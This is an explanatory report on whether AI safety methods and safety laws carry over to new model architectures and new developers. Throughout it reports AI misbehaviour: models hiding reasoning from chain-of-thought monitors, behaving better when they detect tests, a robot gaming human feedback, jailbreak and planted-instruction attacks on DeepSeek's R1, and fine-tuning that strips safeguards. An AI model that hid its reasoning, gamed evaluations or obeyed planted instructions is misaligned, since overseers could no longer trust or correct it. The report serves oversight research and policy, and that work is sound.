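A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what it is doing, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. A model could give words private meanings, or write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Some harmful actions need little reasoning. The paper also lists threats to monitoring that require no new architecture. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, or train the reasoning to be short or inoffensive. Even training the answers to look good could affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

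OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote affect monitorability. It uses two stand-ins for monitorability. One is how much a model can do without written reasoning, which is close to the reverse of necessity. The other is how well a model can control its reasoning when told to, the ability on which Astra scored 60.9%.

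Some architectural changes improved what models could do without written reasoning, and so did lower perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Control over the reasoning depended more on later training, since reinforcement learning and model-written data can both increase it. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect but concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

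*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with greater ability without written reasoning, and argues that looping can add to the effect. Lower perplexity for the same computation is one of the main reasons to adopt a new language-model architecture, so a successful one would probably reduce the model's need to write out its reasoning, making it harder to monitor, even if the architecture contained no loops. The correlation doesn't show that lower perplexity is the cause, because models with low perplexity are usually larger and often deeper, and more depth would let them do more steps without writing them down, whatever their perplexity.

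Some researchers want to make networks much deeper. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, note that frontier models have about 100 layers, roughly as many as GPT-3 had six years ago. They consider it inefficient to turn intermediate reasoning into text, and hope to build networks with ten million layers. Their deeper models were 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations, and they project 3.1 times at 10²⁶. GPT-3 does about four sequential operations per layer, so at that rate a ten-million-layer network would do 40 million per token, 400 times the limit Fabien Roger suggested. The experiments on language models reached only 128 layers, so such a network is a distant prospect, but it could do almost any task without writing out its reasoning.

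OpenAI's findings about how well models can control their reasoning also became outdated quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this weakness as reassuring, and further training seemed to make models less able to control their reasoning. Six months later, Astra could often control its reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to architecture. A safety property can evidently disappear between model generations even when the architecture stays the same.

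The UK's AI Security Institute tests several developers' models before release, which provides a check on what companies report about themselves. In May 2026 it warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties the institute tracks were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

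Without the chain of thought, overseers could still monitor a system through its actions, outputs and other evidence, as the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) points out. But when OpenAI compared monitors in December 2025, those given only actions and outputs did far worse than those given the reasoning.

Training may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought contains information about its output. Suppose a monitor that hasn't read the chain assigns equal probability to a harmful and a harmless answer, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain provided about 0.53 bits of information. The extra training is meant to raise that number. It improved monitorability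 in all three models whose chains the researchers had deliberately degraded, for example by compressing them. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

A developer could use this method on any architecture in which the model writes something before it answers, including looped models. But the method only makes a model more likely to write notes. The model still doesn't need them if its architecture lets it reason without them, so the method offers less protection against a model that is trying to hide its reasoning.

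Text-diffusion models are a harder case, because they can revise the reasoning and the answer together. An overseer could read the drafts between rounds, but it is unclear whether a draft would be a working step or just a rough version of the final text. Outsiders will also struggle to compare any new design with the one before. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers to publish standard monitorability tests in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to report and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

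### Looking inside the network

Interpretability tools differ greatly in how much they depend on a network's architecture. Some analyse a part that only certain architectures have, while others need only a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

| Tool | What a researcher does with it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Sees which earlier tokens the model drew on | Attention layers |
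| Tuned lens | Turns the activations of a middle layer into a guess at the next token | Stacked layers and next-token output |
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to detect a concept in the activations | Activations and labelled examples |
| Steering vector | Adds a pattern to the activations to change behaviour | Activations that the researcher can alter |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, ideally one concept each | Activations, and new training for each model |

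Safety researchers have mostly studied one architecture, the transformer that generates text one token at a time. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 70 works on using interpretability to make language models safer. It includes only transformers of this kind and excludes methods that would require major changes to the architecture. Even within that group, Lee, Cho and colleagues distinguish tools that researchers have to redesign for each model from tools that work on any model, such as changing words in the input and observing the output.

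In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested whether three interpretability tools used on transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV, language models that replace attention with a running summary of fixed size, called the state. Steering vectors changed the models' behaviour, and the team could also steer by altering the state, which transformers don't have. The tuned lens showed predictions improving from layer to layer, much as in transformers. They tested the third tool, probes, on models trained to give wrong answers whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt. The probes could often still find the right answer in the models' activations, which would be useful for overseeing a model whose answers don't reflect all the information it contains.

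In a later study of Mamba, Arnab Sen Sharma and colleagues found that it recalls facts in places similar to those in a transformer, and that an editing method developed for transformers could insert new facts. In another, Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso traced how a small Mamba model predicts the next name in a sentence like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Attention heads move the right name into place in transformers, but in Mamba much of the work happened in layer 39, where a short filter shifted each name one position along before the state stored it. The researchers could reuse the way of investigating, but not the earlier findings about which parts do the work.

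Mamba is a fairly easy test because, like a transformer, it stacks layers that each add to a running total, and it predicts one token at a time. The models tested were also far below frontier size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole field, concludes that researchers have adapted several tools to such models "with varying success", and that it remains open which findings apply to neural networks in general.

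According to the review, safety methods will probably be harder to carry over to diffusion models. Many experiments use the next token as a sign of what a model is about to do, for example whether it will comply with a harmful request. A diffusion model predicts many positions at once and may change them later, so researchers have no single point at which to measure this.

Mixture-of-experts layers already make ordinary transformers harder to study. Researchers often test what a component does by replacing its activations with those from another input and seeing how the output changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the replacement may also change which experts the later layers select, making it hard to tell which change affected the output. A layer that uses eight of its 256 experts for each token has about 400 trillion possible selections.

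A tool may also fail without anyone noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that a failed steering vector doesn't raise an error, and that a monitor built on internal features can miss dangerous activity when those features no longer track the right concept. A developer that moved its probes to a new architecture would first have to produce known cases of bad behaviour in the new model, then show that the probes still detected them. The same applies to looped models, where a probe trained on a layer's first pass might not work on its fourth, even though the weights are identical.

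### What researchers rebuilt after image networks

Interpretability research has moved to a new architecture once before. Barez and colleagues trace its modern form to convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that the early layers of one such network detected edges and the deeper layers detected more complicated patterns. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described circuits in an image network called InceptionV1, including a car detector that combined detectors for windows, bodywork and wheels.

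Some of the tools didn't suit language. Researchers had found what a neuron responded to by adjusting an image pixel by pixel until the neuron was as active as possible, but a word can't be adjusted in such small steps. InceptionV1 also had no attention heads, so in 2021 researchers at Anthropic, including Olah, developed new mathematics to describe how heads move information between tokens. Individual neurons in language models were hard to label, and many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders. By mid-2024, seven years after the transformer appeared, researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

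The general approach survived, since researchers still look for features and the circuits that connect them. Sparse autoencoders draw on work from the 1990s about how the brain represents images. The people carried over too. Olah, for example, moved from image networks at OpenAI to language models at Anthropic.

Rebuilding interpretability tools after the next shift will probably take less than seven years. Few people worked on transformer interpretability before 2020. Many more do now, and they have AI systems to write their code. But developers release new models every few months, so even if rebuilding the tools took only one year, a company could deploy several generations of a new design before it could inspect them as well as it inspects today's models.

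Which methods carry over will depend partly on how much compute they need. Barez and colleagues note that one advanced relative of the sparse autoencoder can take thousands of graphics-processor hours to train on a nine-billion-parameter model. Researchers have to repeat that training for each new model, even if the architecture stays the same. Probes need much less compute and carried over to Mamba, but they usually provide only a coarse understanding, and they detect only what researchers have thought to look for.

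### Training on human preferences

Preference training is the clearest case of a safety method that survived a change of architecture, because it began on networks that had nothing to do with language. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which behaviour was better. A reward model learned to predict the choices, and reinforcement learning trained the agent to behave in ways that scored well. If r is the reward model's score,

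chance that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A clip that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time.

After about 700 comparisons, simulated robots could do several tasks nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true scores. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a scoring rule, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. The robots' reward model was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the Atari reward model was a small image network.

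The formula doesn't depend on what produced A and B, so the method could also work on text. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They replaced the video clips with passages of text and used a language model as the reward model. They also added a penalty for diverging too far from the pretrained model, because otherwise the model could produce gibberish that scored well. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the style of the writing. Three years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

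The main weakness of preference training carried over to language models. On any architecture, this training teaches a system to produce what people approve of, which is safe only as far as people can judge it. In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object. On the Atari game Q*bert, training with real people's feedback failed at the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to judge. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported a similar problem in language models. After a model went through preference training, people with only a few minutes to check each answer approved its wrong answers to reading questions about 24 percentage points more often, although the model had not become better at the task.

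A change in how models are trained has reduced the influence of preference training more than the change of architecture did. Korbak and colleagues observe that before reasoning models, people had written or judged nearly all the data that shaped a model. Reasoning models such as R1 learn much of their behaviour from problems that a program can check, and preference training is only one of several stages. A company can therefore keep using preference training through every architecture shift and find that it accounts for less and less of how its models behave.

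Moving preference training to diffusion language models took some new mathematics, but the people comparing answers didn't have to learn anything new. Some forms of preference training require the probability that the model would write a whole answer. For a left-to-right model, developers can calculate this exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For a diffusion model, they can only estimate it by blanking out different words many times and averaging, and the estimates are noisy. In 2025, Fengqi Zhu and colleagues found ways to reduce the noise and trained the diffusion model LLaDA on 350,000 pairs of answers. The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, followed instructions better than the original and scored 4.7 points higher on a set of school mathematics problems.

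Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, has carried over less well to diffusion models. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that much of its effect in ordinary language models is on the first few tokens of a reply. A diffusion model can fill in the words in almost any order, so those tokens have no such special role. Diffusion models refuse many plainly harmful requests, but several teams found in 2025 that the refusals were unreliable in conditions that don't arise when a model writes from left to right. Zhixin Xie and colleagues found that the middle of the reply mattered more for safety than the start, and that safety training aimed at the middle worked better. A developer that switched to diffusion could probably get refusals as reliable as today's, but it would have to redesign the training and couldn't assume that old test results still applied.

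The method should be easier to apply to world models that control robots, since people can again compare clips of behaviour. Their choices could even train the penalties in LeCun's guardrails. That would be much the same setup as in 2017, with the same risk that a robot learns to look safe on camera without being safe.

### Testing before release

A tester can give a system a task and judge the result without knowing whether it uses attention. Existing tests for dangerous knowledge, hacking skill or dishonesty would work on any new model that reads and writes text. They would be little use for a system like V-JEPA 2, which doesn't read or write text, so testers would need simulated or physical trials.

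Some new designs make it less obvious which setting to test. Looped models can run with more passes than they trained with, and diffusion models can take more or fewer rounds over a passage. If a developer tests a looped model at two passes and a customer runs it at eight, the test covered a weaker system than the one in use. Developers already have this problem with models that can reason for different lengths of time. They can solve it by testing at the highest setting they allow, but only if they control the setting, which they no longer do once someone has downloaded the weights.

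Testing also depends on the system behaving the same way in a test as outside it. But models sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, as Korbak and colleagues noted in 2025, and may then behave better than usual. Good results are therefore weaker evidence than they look. This problem, too, has arisen without an architecture shift.

Continual learning would undermine the most basic assumption of safety testing, that the model people use is the one testers evaluated. If testing takes two weeks and the system updates its weights every night, the tested version will be fourteen updates old when testing ends.

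Small changes could add up. Suppose each nightly update has a 0.1% chance of breaking some safeguard and nothing repairs it. After a year, the chance that the safeguard has failed is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

If a thousand customers each have a copy that learns separately, about 306 of the copies would lack the safeguard, and testing the original would not detect any of them.

Nobody knows the rate for systems built to learn this way, but experiments on ordinary language models suggest that it isn't negligible. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on a harmless set of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. It then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set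 of questions unrelated to code. Both experiments used deliberate bursts of training, however, and a system designed to learn continuously might be better at keeping what it already knew. Its designers would have to solve catastrophic forgetting for the product to work, and a solution might protect safety training too.

An early public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft had designed it to learn from conversations. Users got it to post racist messages in less than a day, and the company withdrew it. Many of the worst posts came from a function that repeated what users typed, so Tay is only partly an example of learning gone wrong. But it shows that some users will try to teach a system bad behaviour if they can.

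Developers can let a system learn in a separate copy, test that copy and release it only if it passes, which turns continual learning back into a series of fixed models. The system then learns more slowly from its users, although fast learning was the appeal of the design. Developers can also run a short set of checks after every update and restore the previous version if one fails. A developer needs about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers. If a thousand separate copies are updated every night, that makes three million questions a night. This is affordable if the questions are short, but not if each check requires an agent to work for several hours. A fixed set of questions also becomes less informative if the system can learn from it.

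The US Food and Drug Administration has faced a mild form of this problem with AI-based medical devices. It lets makers describe in advance which changes they will make and how they will check them, so they don't need a new approval for each one. This approach wouldn't work for a system that learns whatever its users' work requires, because its developer can't list the changes in advance. The developer could still specify limits on behaviour that every version has to stay within.

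It was already becoming less clear when to test a system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for research, internal use and external release, with sandboxes during research and monitoring later. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several oversight practices and that risks now emerge during development, before there is a finished model to test. A system that never stopped learning would always be in development, so its safeguards at release would have to be as strict as those for research.

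In that situation the developer would have to rely more on monitoring the system in use and on external controls, such as limits on which files it can open. Those controls don't depend on the architecture or on fixed weights. But monitoring works best when the overseer can read the reasoning, so a design that learned continuously and also reasoned internally would weaken both safeguards at once.

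| Method | What it assumes | What happened when models changed | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The model writes its reasoning in readable language, preferably because it has to | It has weakened in recent models, and some architectural changes reduce the need to write | How many loops or layers would make it useless, and whether diffusion drafts could replace it |
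| Interpretability | Access to activations, and for some tools attention or next-token output | Researchers rebuilt many tools after image networks, and several later worked on Mamba | Whether the tools work on frontier-sized models of another design |
| Preference training | People can judge the output | It moved from robots and games to language models and then to diffusion, though refusals needed redesigning | Whether its effects last in a system that keeps learning |
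| Testing before release | The model stays fixed and behaves normally during tests | It works on any design that can do the tasks, but models sometimes know that they are in a test | How quickly safeguards would decay under continual learning |

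## Whether safety norms and laws reach new developers

A safety method that works on a new architecture protects people only if the company building that architecture uses the method. Leading developers adopted most of today's safety practices voluntarily, and lawmakers later made a few of them compulsory. A newcomer may never have promised to follow these practices, and it could also fall outside most of the laws, which apply only above a certain amount of training computation.

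### Who kept the Seoul promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk from the company's models would be intolerable and how the company would keep risks below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

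| Company | First strong model | First framework | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | December 2023 | 9 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini, December 2023 | May 2024 | 5 months |
| Meta | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | February 2025 | 7 months |
| xAI | Grok-2, August 2024 | August 2025, after a draft in February | 12 months |
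| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | None by June 2026 | Over 16 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, February 2024 | None by June 2026 | Over 27 months |

Choosing which model counts as a company's first strong one takes judgment. OpenAI's gap would be more than three years if counted from GPT-3, in 2020. But the early leaders had to invent these documents, which later companies could copy. METR offers a draft framework for "Pre-Frontier AI" among its *Published company policies*.

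DeepSeek never signed the safety commitments made at Seoul, so it broke no promise. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did sign, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed both among the signatories that had not published a safety policy. Neither had published one by June 2026, well over a year after the deadline.

Publishing a safety framework may commit a company to little. xAI's August 2025 version set numerical limits for release, such as answering fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous requests. The company reported that it had substantially implemented the framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). But reviewers for the institute's 2026 index called the thresholds "effectively non-binding", because the framework gives nobody clear authority to act when a model crosses one.

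One reviewer complained that none of the leading developers has to apply its safety framework strictly if competitors don't do the same. A newcomer with no framework can therefore lead them to apply theirs less strictly, much as a more careful company could give up readable reasoning because a rival did.

### What the index measures

The Future of Life Institute converts its expert reviewers' letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the grades within each of six domains, then averages the domain scores. In July 2026, Anthropic scored 2.66, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. xAI fell from fourth in the previous edition to seventh.

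The newcomers score much lower than the early leaders, but these scores depend heavily on what a company publishes. If DeepSeek wrote a framework that earned a C, worth 2.0, in the domain where it now has an F, its overall score would rise by about 2.0 / 6 ≈ 0.33, to 0.80. It would then overtake xAI without changing its models.

Only one domain, current harms, focuses on how models behave and what damage they have done. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C- there and Meta got a D-, although Meta is the only one of the three that has published a framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore warns readers not to treat the scores as certificates of how safely individual models perform.

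The institute also relies mainly on public information and can't check companies' claims. It sent all nine companies a survey, and xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba didn't answer. When it rated whistleblowing policies, it gave no points where it had no information, so a company that kept its policy private could get the same score as one that had none. The low grades are good evidence that outsiders can hold these companies to few commitments, but weaker evidence of what the companies do internally.

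The index is least useful for assessing the companies most likely to introduce a new architecture. It selects developers mainly by whether they have released highly capable models, so it doesn't grade Safe Superintelligence, LeCun's company or Core Automation. METR's list of twelve companies with frameworks has a similar gap, as the youngest company on it was xAI, founded in 2023.

### What outsiders found in DeepSeek's R1

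DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a newcomer reaching the front, and outside researchers tested it within days of its release in January 2025. A team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania took 50 harmful requests from a standard collection and used an automated method to rephrase them to try to get models to comply. R1 complied with all 50. The same kind of attack succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 96% against Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta had signed the Seoul safety commitments, yet Llama complied with only two fewer requests than R1, so arriving late can't be the whole explanation for R1's result.

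The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an updated R1 that September. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1 were also about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in their tasks. The centre's job includes assessing foreign competitors, so it had some reason to stress the contrast, but the choice of tests is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

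DeepSeek published its own safety tests the same month, eight months after releasing R1. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and considerably better with a separate filter. DeepSeek runs that filter on its own service, but anyone who downloads R1 can leave it out.

### Why later companies publish less

Small size, the most sympathetic explanation for not publishing a safety policy, doesn't fit the record well. Magic, a coding start-up, published a policy in July 2024, before it had a model close to the frontier. Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies, has published none.

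Some companies have the better excuse that their models pose less risk. A model adds little danger if equally capable models are already available. The institute kept DeepSeek in its 2026 index because of its continued investment, although none of its models were among the ten most capable when the companies were chosen. The excuse doesn't work for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which matched o1 in mathematics. Risk also depends on safeguards, since a slightly weaker model that answers dangerous requests may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

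Indifference probably explains part of it. The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The Chinese companies are harder to judge because they work under a different system. China requires developers to register public chatbots and pass a government security assessment, which deals largely with content. A company that satisfies the government may see no reason to publish a framework for foreigners. The reviewers called deferring to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. That seems fair, but these companies are still under government oversight.

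Whether a developer publishes a safety framework depends more on its incentives than on its size. Anthropic and OpenAI gained credibility with customers, staff and governments by publishing frameworks, whereas DeepSeek won users around the world without one. An entrant with a clearly better new design would be in DeepSeek's position. People would want its model even if the company hadn't published a framework, which makes the law more important.

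### Two American laws with one threshold

California's SB 53 shows how a leader's practice can spread beyond the companies that chose it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) notes that major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough. The legislature then made them compulsory for large developers. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

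The law applies to a "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

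The heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a framework and follow it, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law leaves the content of these documents largely to the company. It requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard for doing so, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

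New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that the governor signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit and banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, so it could have applied to newcomers who used little computing power of their own. The amendments of March 2026 removed all three provisions and adopted California's thresholds almost word for word.

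New York still differs in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in requiring large ones to file an ownership statement and help fund the regulator. The main penalties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. A small company above the compute threshold would have duties but face little penalty for ignoring them.

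### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has lower compute thresholds and no revenue test. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though developers who release their models under open licences are exempt from some of these duties. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

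| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | About 10²³ for basic duties, more than 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | The same | None |
| Basic duties | Short report on each model, incident reports | The same, with a faster deadline | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
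| Heavier duties | Framework, summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus an ownership statement and a fee | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

Developers of models released before August 2025, such as the original R1, have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For newer models, the Commission's AI Office can already demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a company with almost no revenue can be fined up to €15 million.

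Most large developers plan to show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". The chapter requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to give the AI Office an unredacted safety framework, so Mistral may have a framework that the public hasn't seen.

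The code is also the only one of these sets of rules with an explicit provision on monitorability. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory's model report to explain any material change in the risks. Its examples include a much more efficient or capable new architecture and a chain of thought that people find less legible. A signatory can sometimes deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send this explanation without delay. As Constantin observes, the code requires companies to file with the AI Office what researchers requested in their 2025 position paper.

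A developer that makes its model's reasoning unreadable must report the change to the AI Office, but it can still release the model if it can justify the remaining risk as acceptable. The public may never see the full report. SB 53 has no rule this specific, but it requires a large developer's framework to address the risk of a model evading oversight when the company uses it internally.

### A model that needs twenty times less computation

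Suppose a start-up with little revenue develops an architecture that needs a twentieth of the computation. It trains a model that performs as well as a transformer trained with 10²⁶ operations, using

10²⁶ / 20 = 5 × 10²⁴

This is a twentieth of the American threshold, so the start-up has no duties under SB 53 and will have none under RAISE when that law takes effect in January. It doesn't have to publish a report on the model. If the model escaped the company's control and hurt someone, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to report it. In Europe, the start-up has the basic duties because the model took well over 10²³ operations to train. That total is only half of 10²⁵, so the start-up doesn't have the duties on systemic risk unless the Commission intervenes.

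The next table shows what happens as the company grows, assuming its twentyfold advantage holds at larger scale and both American laws are in force.

| Operations used | Transformer of equal ability | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | No duties | Basic duties |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | No duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶, little revenue | 4 × 10²⁷ | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties |
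| 2 × 10²⁶, over $500 million the year before | 4 × 10²⁷ | Basic and heavier duties | Systemic-risk duties |

By the time the start-up had to publish a framework in California, its model would match a transformer trained with forty times the threshold compute. The revenue test adds more delay because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that launched its first product in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December wouldn't count as large until January 2028.

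The example is less far-fetched than it may seem. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Reinforcement learning added comparatively little. R1, an ordinary transformer, matched o1 on a mathematics competition while using less computation than the imaginary start-up. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation o1 took, so we don't know exactly how much more efficient R1 was.

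A leader that adopted the new design could also have fewer legal duties. If it trained its next flagship with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would fall outside the American definition of a frontier model, and the company wouldn't have to publish a report on it. This is less likely than the start-up's case, because a leader would probably use the saved computation to train a larger model. A developer that converted an existing model would find it harder to avoid these duties, since the American laws count the operations used in the original training as well as those used in later modifications.

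### Whether regulators can step in anyway

California's regulators can't designate a model that falls below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

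New York gave its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, more freedom to write rules and add reporting requirements. But the statute itself sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, so a rule covering models below that threshold would probably face a challenge in court. The office's first yearly report, which can recommend changes to the law, is due in 2028.

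Without new legislation, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach match those of models above the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from an independent scientific panel. The criteria include test results and the model's size and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms improve, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

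The start-up in the example could therefore face the full European rules, but the AI Office would first have to notice how capable its model was. The provision under which developers would report a new architecture covers only those that have signed the code and already have a model classed as posing systemic risk, so the office would hear promptly about a leading developer's new design but might learn about the start-up's from the news. The code also allows simpler compliance for small companies and may exempt them from some reporting, so even after designation the start-up might tell the office less than a leading developer would.

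Designating a model doesn't settle what its developer must do to make it safe. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that providers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and they don't have to disclose those choices as decisions. She proposes a public list of the choices that every provider would have to explain. The list would be particularly useful for an unfamiliar architecture, because the AI Office would have no earlier models to compare it with.

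### Measuring what a model can do

One remedy is a capability trigger, a rule that applies once a model can do certain things, however little computation its training took. For example, Magic promised in its 2024 policy to run a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on a programming benchmark. A law of this kind would cover the start-up's model as soon as somebody tested it.

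The difficulty is deciding who has to test. If every developer had to, the rule would burden thousands of companies whose models pose no unusual danger. If only developers above a lower compute threshold had to, the rule would still miss dangerous models trained with less compute. A testing threshold of 10²⁴ operations would cover the start-up in the example, but not a developer using an algorithm as efficient as the one Byrnes expects.

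Capability triggers are also harder to apply before training. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that let a company know in advance whether the law will cover it, and that outsiders can verify. Computation meets both criteria fairly well, because a company has to plan it and cloud providers have records of it. A capability score is available only after training, and the developer could lower it through its choice of how to run the test. The model might also underperform because it recognised the test. Another proposal, limits based on pretraining loss, is meant to track ability more closely than computation does.

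These objections are stronger against using capability alone than against combining it with a compute threshold. A regulator could require developers to run a short test on any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and reserve the heavier duties for models that do well on it. The EU's power to designate models is already close to this, except that the AI Office has to start the process.

### Regulating the company

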